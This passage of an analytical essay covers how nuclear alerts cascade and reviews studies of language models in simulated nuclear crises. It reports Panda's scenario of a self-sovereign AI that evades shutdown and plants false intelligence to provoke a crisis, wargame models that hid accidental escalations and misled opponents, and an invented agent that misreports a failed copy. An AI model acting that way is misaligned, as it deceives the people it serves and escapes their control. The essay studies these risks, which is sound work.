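Above 1 the formula no longer applies, and the chain may grow without limit. It can also die out early by luck. If the number of alerts that each one sets off follows a Poisson distribution, the probability q that the chain dies out is the smaller solution of

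q = e^(−m(1 − q))

For m = 1.5, q is about 42 per cent, so the chain runs away about 58 per cent of the time.

The number of controllers also matters. Suppose every alert is visible to the other n − 1 controllers and each reacts with a probability of 0.2. Then m is 0.2 × (n − 1). With three levee boards, m is 0.4, and a first alert leads to fewer than two alerts in total, on average. With six boards, m reaches 1, although each board is no more likely to react to an alert than before. A larger group also has more gauges that can fail, so it will have more first alerts.

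The model leaves out several things. Governments have only a few levels of readiness, so a real chain cannot grow forever, and a runaway chain would end at the highest level, where a launch is easiest. The model also keeps m constant, although a second alert within an hour is likely to frighten people more than the first, or to make them stop and talk. It treats observers as independent, although allies share intelligence and tend to react together. It also includes only reactions that raise the tension, but a controller who sees an alert may back down.

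An accident in October 1962 shows how an alert can make people more likely to believe the next alarm. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. The pilots knew that nobody held practice drills at DEFCON 3, so they believed that war had begun. A car raced out and stopped the aircraft as they started down the runway. In an ordinary week, the same signal might well have been a drill, and the pilots would have had less reason to believe it meant war.

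### The American alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and the superpowers airlifted arms to opposite sides. By 24 October Israel had surrounded Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon proposing that both countries send troops to enforce the ceasefire. He added that if the United States would not act jointly, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

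Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, describes an overreaction on each side. Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about acting alone, as a bluff. Nobody in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, meant to send troops or expected a military response. Brezhnev also saw an Israeli onslaught where the Americans saw quiet, possibly because of poor communications. Officials in Washington took a pause in the Soviet airlift to Egypt as a sign that troops might be coming.

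Nixon took no part when a group led by his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, met late that night. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered DEFCON 3. When the group learned that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes were getting ready in Budapest, it responded by alerting an airborne division and sending aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

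The escalation stopped in Moscow. Victor Israelyan, a Foreign Ministry official who attended the Politburo's meeting the next day, recalled it twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Soviet intelligence had reported the alert quickly. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said they should have answered mobilisation with mobilisation, and the defence minister wanted to call up at least 50,000 men. The prime minister replied that the United States would not start a war and that the Soviet Union had no reason to. Brezhnev then asked whether they might give no response at all. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of the others agreed.

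Israelyan gives the army's unreadiness as the main reason. A second reason was that a congress of "peace-loving forces" was about to open in Moscow, where Brezhnev was to speak to more than 3,000 delegates. The belief that the other side does not want a war might restrain leaders in many crises, but few alerts coincide with such a congress. A better prepared army might also have given the defence minister a stronger case.

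The episode is an imperfect test of the loop, because the American alert was meant partly as a threat. Kissinger wanted to shock Moscow out of intervening, and later said he could not risk assuming that Brezhnev was bluffing. That was reasonable given what he knew. But if Israelyan is right, Moscow had no plan to intervene, and the alert's main effect was to delay Brezhnev's speech by a day. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, draws on newer Soviet documents and also blames bad crisis management rather than a Soviet plan to weaken American influence.

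The alert also created new chances for error. On 25 October mechanics repairing a klaxon at an air base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base, and B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officer recalled them before any took off. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation thinks that Soviet commanders, who were already watching American forces move, could have drawn a dangerous conclusion if the officer had been slower to correct the mistake.

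### Trading programs on 6 May 2010

Financial markets have produced a much faster loop, with a record of every trade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began using a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The program therefore sold faster when other traders bought and sold more.

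High-frequency traders, whose computers hold contracts only briefly, at first bought some of what the program was selling. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. They tended to take the last few contracts on offer at each price just before the price moved, which pushed it further and left slower traders with the losses. The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By the end, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

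At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American regulators CFTC and SEC, the pause begins when the next trades would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. Like prearranged alerts, each order is a sensible precaution for its owner, but many together can cause the fall that everyone feared.

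The pause did not protect the whole market, and many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, and some securities traded for a single cent. The New York Stock Exchange had its own system for slowing trade in shares whose prices moved too fast. Some traders told the CFTC and SEC that this made matters worse because it sent sell orders to exchanges that were still running at full speed and had fewer buyers. Others thought it gave buyers time to come forward. A pause that covers only one of several linked markets may shift selling to the others.

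The timing of the recovery is good evidence, but not proof, that the five-second pause helped. The exchange's system stops trading only after an extreme movement, when some rebound may be likely anyway. It had also paused trading several times during the 2008 financial crisis, and a fuller test would compare those pauses with similar falls in which trading continued.

Several differences limit how far the market result applies to weapons. The exchange could stop every trader in the contract at once, and nobody has that power over two rival states. Falling prices also attract buyers, who expect to profit when others have sold too cheaply, whereas a government rarely gains by standing down while its rival prepares for war. Most importantly, the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, but nobody can undo an attack. The result therefore applies best to the early steps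 of an alert, which governments can still reverse. A short compulsory delay could be very useful for those steps, as long as a country's forces would survive it.

### Why most alerts have died out

Some reactions lower the tension. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the east coast of the United States, where they could have hit bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. Bracken recounts that the American command raised the alert at several bases and moved bombers to other airfields to show Moscow that it knew. The Soviet side apparently saw the bombers move, and the submarines soon returned to their usual stations. The exchange ended after two rounds, probably because each side could guess what the other wanted. In a crisis, the same dispersal of bombers could have looked like preparation for an attack.

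Leaders have also chosen not to react. In October 1962 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, could decide whether to follow the American order to go to DEFCON 3. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. But according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, several of Norstad's subordinates raised readiness at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. In the model, restraint by one person at the top reduces m only if the commanders below hold back too.

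These cases don't show that m has always been low. Even if m were 1.5, two separate chains would both die out about 17 per cent of the time. Five would all die out only about 1 per cent of the time, so a long run of harmless alerts would be strong evidence of a low m if the conditions were alike. But most alerts have happened in quiet times, when ordinary checks restrain the reaction, and as Bracken points out, the purpose of a high alert is to remove some of those checks.

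Bracken's example of a chain that did not die out is the mobilisation of 1914. In the last few days before the war, but not earlier, it worked like a ratchet and could move Europe only towards war.

### Third parties who start the loop

Somebody could cause the first alert on purpose. Strategists speak of *catalytic war* when a third party's deliberate actions start a war between two nuclear-armed states or worsen an existing crisis between them. The nuclear analyst Panda (2026) explains in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that earlier writers usually pictured the third party as a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group. The third party may want only a crisis, for example to draw a powerful patron into its dispute. Egypt came close to this in 1973, when President Anwar Sadat went to war partly to make Washington intervene in the peace process. His pleas for help against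 Israel led to Brezhnev's letter.

According to *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021), many strategists considered catalytic war unworkable because the instigator would have to deceive at least one government about who had attacked it and then escape discovery. Johnson argues that digital technology has made this easier. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a 2016 case in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. The case shows that a crude fabrication can reach a minister and provoke a public threat, but not that it can change the readiness of any missile.

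Panda suggests that the third party could soon be a "self-sovereign" AI system, meaning one that earns enough to pay for its own computing power and keeps running without human help. It would be hard to shut down and would not need access to any nuclear weapon. In one of Panda's scenarios, the system poses online as an independent analyst and becomes known for accurate reports on a country's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads forward. A rival's intelligence service believes the report because the source has never been wrong, and the rival raises its alert level. In other scenarios, the system forges messages between governments or pays a militia to start fighting on a disputed border.

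The motive is the weakest part of the argument. Panda accepts that reasonably well-aligned systems should not set out to cause a nuclear war, and a system that depends on data centres would have a lot to lose from one. But such a system might gain from a smaller crisis. If two nuclear powers were about to agree on rules that threatened its computing supply, a quarrel between them could protect that supply. The system might then misjudge how far the quarrel would go, as human governments have.

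The fake analyst would also have to fool people who have their own satellites and, as Panda notes, presumably AI tools of similar ability. It seems more likely to me that a government would discover an AI system at work in a crisis and be unable to tell who controls it. Panda points out that frightened officials might assume it belonged to their adversary. They could then retaliate even if the system had been doing something unrelated, such as stealing money.

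The damage from a first alert depends largely on how strongly the two states react to each other, whoever sets it off. Measures that weaken these reactions therefore also protect against instigators neither side has identified.

### Hotlines, notices and rules at sea

Small improvements can have large effects when m is near 1. A measure that prevented a third of reactions would reduce m from 0.9 to 0.6, and the expected number of alerts from 10 to 2.5. If m were 1.5, the same measure would reduce it to 1. Every chain would then eventually die out, though some would grow long first.

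The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 so that their leaders could question each other and explain their actions. Its record is mixed. On 23 October 1973 Brezhnev used it to accuse Israel of treachery and hint that Washington was involved. Nixon replied the same day, but the exchange did not prevent the alert a day later. The Soviet ambassador had given Kissinger the letter that triggered the alert by telephone, so the alert did not result from a lack of contact. Contact was more useful afterwards. Burr reports that the ambassador called angrily about the alert, and that Kissinger played it down and promised to cancel it the next day. On 26 October Brezhnev used the hotline again to ask Nixon to get supplies through to the trapped Egyptian army. Kissinger passed the message to Israel's ambassador while pressing Israel to give way, and by the next morning Israel had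 accepted a supply convoy.

Nobody in Washington used the hotline during the false alarm of November 1979 to ask about Soviet intentions or to explain why American aircraft were taking off. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calls this "culpable negligence". The criticism seems partly fair. A short message explaining the take-offs would have been useful even if it had arrived late, because Soviet officers might have been puzzling over them long after the alarm ended. Asking Moscow whether it had launched an attack would have achieved little, since an attacker would deny it and the alarm lasted only about six minutes.

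Advance notice can prevent an alarm. On 26 October 1962, a missile test from Florida worried operators at an American radar station until they worked out its course. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports that commanders then ordered that warning stations be told of test launches beforehand and hear the countdown. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of their long-range missiles. The Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 showed that such notice works only if it reaches the radar operators.

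A 1972 agreement barred American and Soviet warships from simulating attacks on each other, required them to keep clear of each other's formations and set up signals to announce dangerous manoeuvres. The two navies also met to review incidents. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s. Relations had also improved for other reasons in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline, but it did address the kind of confusion that B-59's crew faced in 1962.

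A government can also build a delay into its own forces by *de-alerting* them, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, treats the dispute over de-alerting as a tension between the risks of intended and unintended use. But a government might put the warheads back during a crisis, and its rival would be seriously alarmed and hurry to do the same. De-alerting therefore works best when each side keeps some weapons that can survive an attack, such as those on submarines, so that neither loses much by being slower.

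Some of these arrangements have survived recent hostility better than weapons treaties have. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. That day the United States said the two countries had agreed to resume a high-level military dialogue that stopped shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* notes that their armed forces had kept an emergency line open throughout the war. The 1988 agreement on launch notices is separate from New START, so the treaty's expiry did not by itself end it.

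Progress since then has been slight. In February the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start nuclear talks as soon as possible, according to AFP's *Russia, US agreed that renewing nuclear talks necessary* (2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States had still not taken up Moscow's offer to keep the treaty's limits. Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks in November, but it has no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said their declaration would not force anybody to comply. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that Xi called at the same meeting for open channels and early consultation to prevent miscalculation. That would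 be a sensible use of the dialogue, if it takes place.

### What messages can and cannot settle

Even a hotline cannot make two honest governments completely sure of each other if messages may get lost. Computer scientists call this the *coordinated attack problem*. Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have not agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

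Suppose the first general proposes an attack at dawn. He cannot rely on the second to join him until he receives a reply. But the second general does not know whether the reply arrived, so he needs an acknowledgement, and the first general then does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of messages solves this problem.

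To see why, we can imagine the shortest exchange of messages after which both generals would attack. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether the messenger was captured, so he attacks either way. A safe plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other must attack even if the last message fails to arrive. But then that message was unnecessary, and the exchange was not the shortest. We can remove each remaining message by the same argument, until the generals would have to attack without any communication, which the problem rules out. So under a plan that is certain to prevent a lone attack, neither general ever attacks.

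The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle that shows how this differs from everyone knowing the same fact. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Suppose their father announces this aloud and asks each whether they can tell if they are muddy. Both at first say no. Each then realises that the other must have seen mud, and concludes that their own forehead is muddy. If he had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing. For the same reason, a joint statement or a conference call can do more to calm two governments than separate private assurances.

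The generals' problem applies to two governments on alert if each refuses to hold back until it is certain that the other will. But few decisions require certainty. In the earlier pre-emption example, a state struck first only if it put the chance of an attack above 20 per cent. Suppose two such states each expect the other to strike, and each message between them has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. The first state offers to hold back if the second confirms that it will too. The second receives the offer, sends its confirmation and holds back, because the confirmation has only a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. If the confirmation arrives, the first state also holds back.

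This succeeds 81 per cent of the time. If each state sends three copies of its message and the losses are independent, it succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time. The states never reach common knowledge, and a small risk remains that one will hold back while the other strikes, but they are far safer than if they had refused to act without certainty. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of shared knowledge that many real systems can attain. One kind guarantees that everyone acts within a fixed time of one another, which is useful because two governments that are standing down rarely need to do so in the same second.

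Backup communication routes help less if they all depend on the same equipment. On 24 November 1961, every line between Strategic Air Command and NORAD went dead at once. The commands had several supposedly independent routes, including commercial telephone circuits, so a simultaneous failure looked like enemy action. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crews stood by until a bomber near Greenland radioed the radar station there and reported that no attack had taken place.

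A reliable channel doesn't guarantee that a message is honest. A government planning a surprise attack would also promise to hold back, and would confirm the promise as often as its rival liked. Promises are most useful when the other side can check them against something it can observe. In 1978, for example, the American navy could track the Soviet submarines with underwater microphones as they moved back out into the Atlantic.

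## How AI agents behave when several can escalate

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had pairs of large language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models could not check each other's promises to hold back. Payne recorded their private reasoning as well as their moves.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, while the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

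On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. A signal could therefore build or ruin a model's reputation, but it could not lead the opponent to hold back on that turn.

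The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Returning all forces to their starting positions had a value of 0, all-out conventional war 100, a tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and full nuclear war 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not these numbers.

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that acted higher on the escalation ladder generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result.

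Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear options begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it. Gemini matched its signals half the time overall, and described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool.

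No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules probably explain part of it, because a concession gave up territory and the rules did not list a negotiated settlement as a way for a game to end.

### What the 95, 86 and 75 per cent figures measure

Press reports of the study disagree about its main numbers. According to Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. This is Payne's own figure, and it means that 20 of the 21 games included an action at 450 or above. The exception appears to be a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. (The paper also uses 95 per cent for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.)

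The figure may overstate how often the models chose to use the weapons. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike on the ladder, so a count of everything at 450 or above can include a game with a threat but no strike. It may also include strikes that the game's accident rule caused.

Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical nuclear use in about 75 per cent of games. This figure may be an average of the three models' separate rates, which were 86 per cent for Claude, 79 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.2. Those rates measure how often each player used tactical nuclear weapons. The share of games with tactical use is higher, because a game counts even if only one player uses them.

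The 86 per cent figure is the most misleading. It is the share of games, 18 of 21, in which the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, but Jacobs takes it to mean that the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning called appropriate. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of moving that action one to three steps up the ladder, depending on the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation.

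Payne counted at least 268 nuclear-level actions, or nearly 13 a game. If each had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game with 13 of them would have at least one accident about 75 per cent of the time, so accidents in most games were to be expected. The models were responsible for entering the range where accidents happened, but not for the accidents themselves.

The paper records three full nuclear wars, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two involved GPT-5.2, which, according to the main text, chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into full war. A few footnotes say instead that GPT-5.2 chose full war.

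After an accident, the game privately notified the model that its action had gone further than intended, and prompted it to consider saying so. No model ever told its opponent, and some planned to exploit the impression that they were reckless. The opponents, who saw only the action, treated it as a sign of aggression or bad character. An accident could thus lead to inadvertent escalation, because the opponent responded deliberately but misunderstood what had happened. An explanation from the model might have corrected the mistake, if the opponent had believed it.

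### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline, but won six of its eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

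In one game limited to 20 turns, GPT-5.2 had to defend its government against a rival trying to overthrow it. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional operation. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing again. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The game's accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

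The change makes sense because a player who expects another turn can hold back and still escalate later if things go badly. On the last turn, that option is gone, and so is the risk of later retaliation. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in a contest over mineral deposits, noting that it was behind and had no future turn to recover in.

But the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The story about the threatened government included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that this makes the effect of time hard to separate from the effect of the story. He also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike story when no deadline was enforced. That would suggest that the deadline had an effect of its own, but those rounds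 do not appear in his list of the nine open-ended games. Running every story both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

The first-strike story also tests pre-emption. It warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and both sides apparently received the same warning. In one game Gemini launched a full nuclear war by the fourth turn, reasoning that its chance to strike first was disappearing. In another game, Claude, playing against Gemini, noticed that the briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini then de-escalated too. Claude later built up its own threats and won, so its patience was partly tactical, but it avoided a war over an unconfirmed warning.

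### Responses to nuclear threats and strikes

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the main text gives 18 per cent, while an appendix table gives 14 per cent (4 of 28), a difference of one case. Opponents backed down about as rarely after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", at 27 per cent.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats provoked more often than they deterred. The figures support a narrower claim, because an opponent that didn't de-escalate may have carried on as before rather than escalated. The scoring also penalised a side for backing down while its opponent stayed high on the escalation ladder. Still, a threat that doesn't change the opponent's behaviour has failed, and in a real crisis the side that made it would have to carry it out or be exposed as bluffing.

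The outcome also depended heavily on which models played. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear weapons on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns without going above nuclear signalling. Each model was equally believable to its copy, but Claude played aggressively and GPT-5.2 played moderately.

### Eight countries run by one model

In an earlier experiment with more players, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model act for each of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send any number of messages and take up to three actions from a list that ran from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Some games started with an invasion, some with a cyberattack,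 and some with no conflict.

All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Most did so even when the game began peacefully. The countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The models' explanations included deterrence and the advantage of striking first.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version with a small open model, Mistral-7B, to test whether simple changes would reduce escalation. One change was to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Another was to ask the model to write down its thoughts before acting. The table shows each version's average escalation score per country over ten games. A peaceful action can score −2 and a nuclear attack 60.

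| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

A fourth prompt, which summarised academic advice on escalation in about 50 words, lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to apply an idea to its own plan seems to have worked much better than giving it information.

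Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation is easy to prevent, but the evidence on nuclear weapons is limited. The original version produced 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across ten games. The de-escalation prompt reduced this to zero, but if all six came from one or two games, ten more games without any would prove little. Even with that prompt, the average escalation score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the original.

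More importantly, one model played all eight countries, so every country received the calming prompt at once. If only one had received it, Payne's results suggest that the others might have taken advantage of its restraint. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. A government whose AI adviser lost ground in this way would be tempted to remove the prompt. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether countries achieved their other goals, so their results don't show how much restraint hindered those goals.

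### One model, two very different answers

Two studies from August 2026 show how much models' recommendations depend on the question they are asked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, with no opponent and no later turns. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and making nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

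*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented the decision as the last round of a board game. The model advised a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The model was told that this power's leaders expected to win and that a launch would win the game at once. In one version, the nuclear power was already certain to win without launching. The two studies had three models in common.

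| Model | Recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios | Launched in Touchent's game when already winning (English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | under 2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | under 2% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 53% |

A single "launch rate" for a model therefore means very little. Dramatic wording alone does not seem to explain the gap. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option. The additions increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for the most affected model and had no significant effect on most of the others. The rules of Touchent's game, which made a launch safe, final and certain to win, probably mattered more.

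Language also affected launch rates. When Touchent asked in Japanese instead of English, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero where the strike was unnecessary, and from 93 to 17 per cent where the two sides were level. In a separate test, Touchent told the model which language to reason in. When the question was in English, reasoning in Japanese instead of English cut the launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and the deaths of millions, although the prompt mentioned neither.

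This result is striking, but changing the language would be a poor safeguard, because five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition regardless of language. When launching was the only way for Claude Sonnet to avoid defeat, Japanese lowered its launch rate only from 97 to 90 per cent. As with GPT-5.2's deadlines, the model showed the least restraint when it had the most to lose by holding back.

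### Five copies of an unsteady adviser

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. This inconsistency is a nuisance when there is a single adviser, since the user can ask again, but it is more serious when several commands can each act on advice from their own copy of the model.

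Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when given a certain set of facts. If five commands ask separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will receive that recommendation. This is the unilateralist's curse, except that the actors are copies of one model and differ through random variation rather than opinion. Lowering the sampling temperature would reduce the variation, but the copies would then tend to make the same mistakes. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

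The models also gave countries different advice in identical situations. On average they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may reflect real differences in policy. But an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move would see a rival about three times as ready as the United States to threaten or launch a nuclear strike, which could strengthen the case for acting first.

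### Are the games too artificial?

Nothing real is at stake in any of these studies, and a model may treat a simulated war as a game to be won. Touchent chose a board-game setting partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. His launch rates therefore describe models that had, in effect, been given permission to launch as part of a game. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, and the models still escalated. However, the models could have guessed that the situation was invented, because the countries were named after colours.

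A better objection is that the studies lack a human baseline. Payne compares his models mainly with the leaders of 1962, who faced a real crisis rather than a scored game. People, too, might use nuclear weapons freely in a game that rewarded it. According to Jensen and colleagues, an experiment by Lamparth and others found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, but neither could use nuclear weapons. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses the choices of student teams in four geopolitical simulations as its baseline. Students are not heads of government, but having people play Payne's game would show how much of the escalation comes from its rules.

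Neither the rules nor the models' training can fully explain how the agents behaved. GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently under the same rules, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from one setting to another. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and answered the question in their paper's title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with the subtitle "We Don't Know."

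Payne's games had only two players, whereas many of the dangers described so far grow with the number of controllers. Rivera and colleagues used eight players, but all eight ran on the same model. Neither design shows what happens when many different models face the same crisis, as they probably would if several governments bought their systems from different companies. One Gemini among seven cautious models might provoke the rest into escalating, or the rest might learn to ignore it.

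The companies have also replaced the models in Payne's study, as he expected. Newer models are not reliably less likely to escalate. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched an unnecessary strike in Touchent's English tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company and generation, did so 40 per cent of the time. Results for one version, whether alarming or reassuring, are therefore weak evidence about the next.

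Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But the models can still influence the people who do, by summarising intelligence or listing options, as the false report about a Chinese ship showed. For that use, unstable advice is a bigger concern than any particular launch rate. An official in a real crisis is likely to tell the model that the situation is urgent, with a deadline and high stakes, and GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under those conditions.

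### Agents that pay bills and delete files

Most AI agents write software, move data and buy things, and several agents in one company may each be able to delete a database or send a payment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the ways such groups can fail into miscoordination, where agents want the same result but their actions do not fit together; conflict, where they want different results; and collusion, where they cooperate at somebody else's expense. One case the report lists is Germany's retail petrol market, where pricing software may have colluded.

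Miscoordination needs no fear, hostility or bad judgement. Suppose, in an invented example, that several purchasing agents can each pay an overdue invoice. Each looks at the ledger once, at a random moment in an eight-hour day, and pays if the invoice is still open. A payment takes an hour to appear in the ledger. The invoice gets paid twice if a second agent looks within an hour of the first. With n agents, the probability of this is

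P = 1 − (7/8)^n

This is 23 per cent for two agents, 49 per cent for five and 74 per cent for ten. Every agent follows its instructions and reads the ledger correctly. The delay causes the problem, because during it each agent can act but cannot see what the others have done.

A *cascade* occurs when one agent's error becomes the next agent's starting point. For example, one agent copies a company's customer records to a new server and reports that the copy is complete, although the last few files failed. A second agent, which sees only the report, deletes the originals to save space. A third finds a backup that no longer matches any live database and deletes that too. The first agent did not know about the planned deletion, the second never saw the new server, and the third did not know that its backup was the last full copy. The files that failed to copy are now lost, although no single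 step looked reckless.

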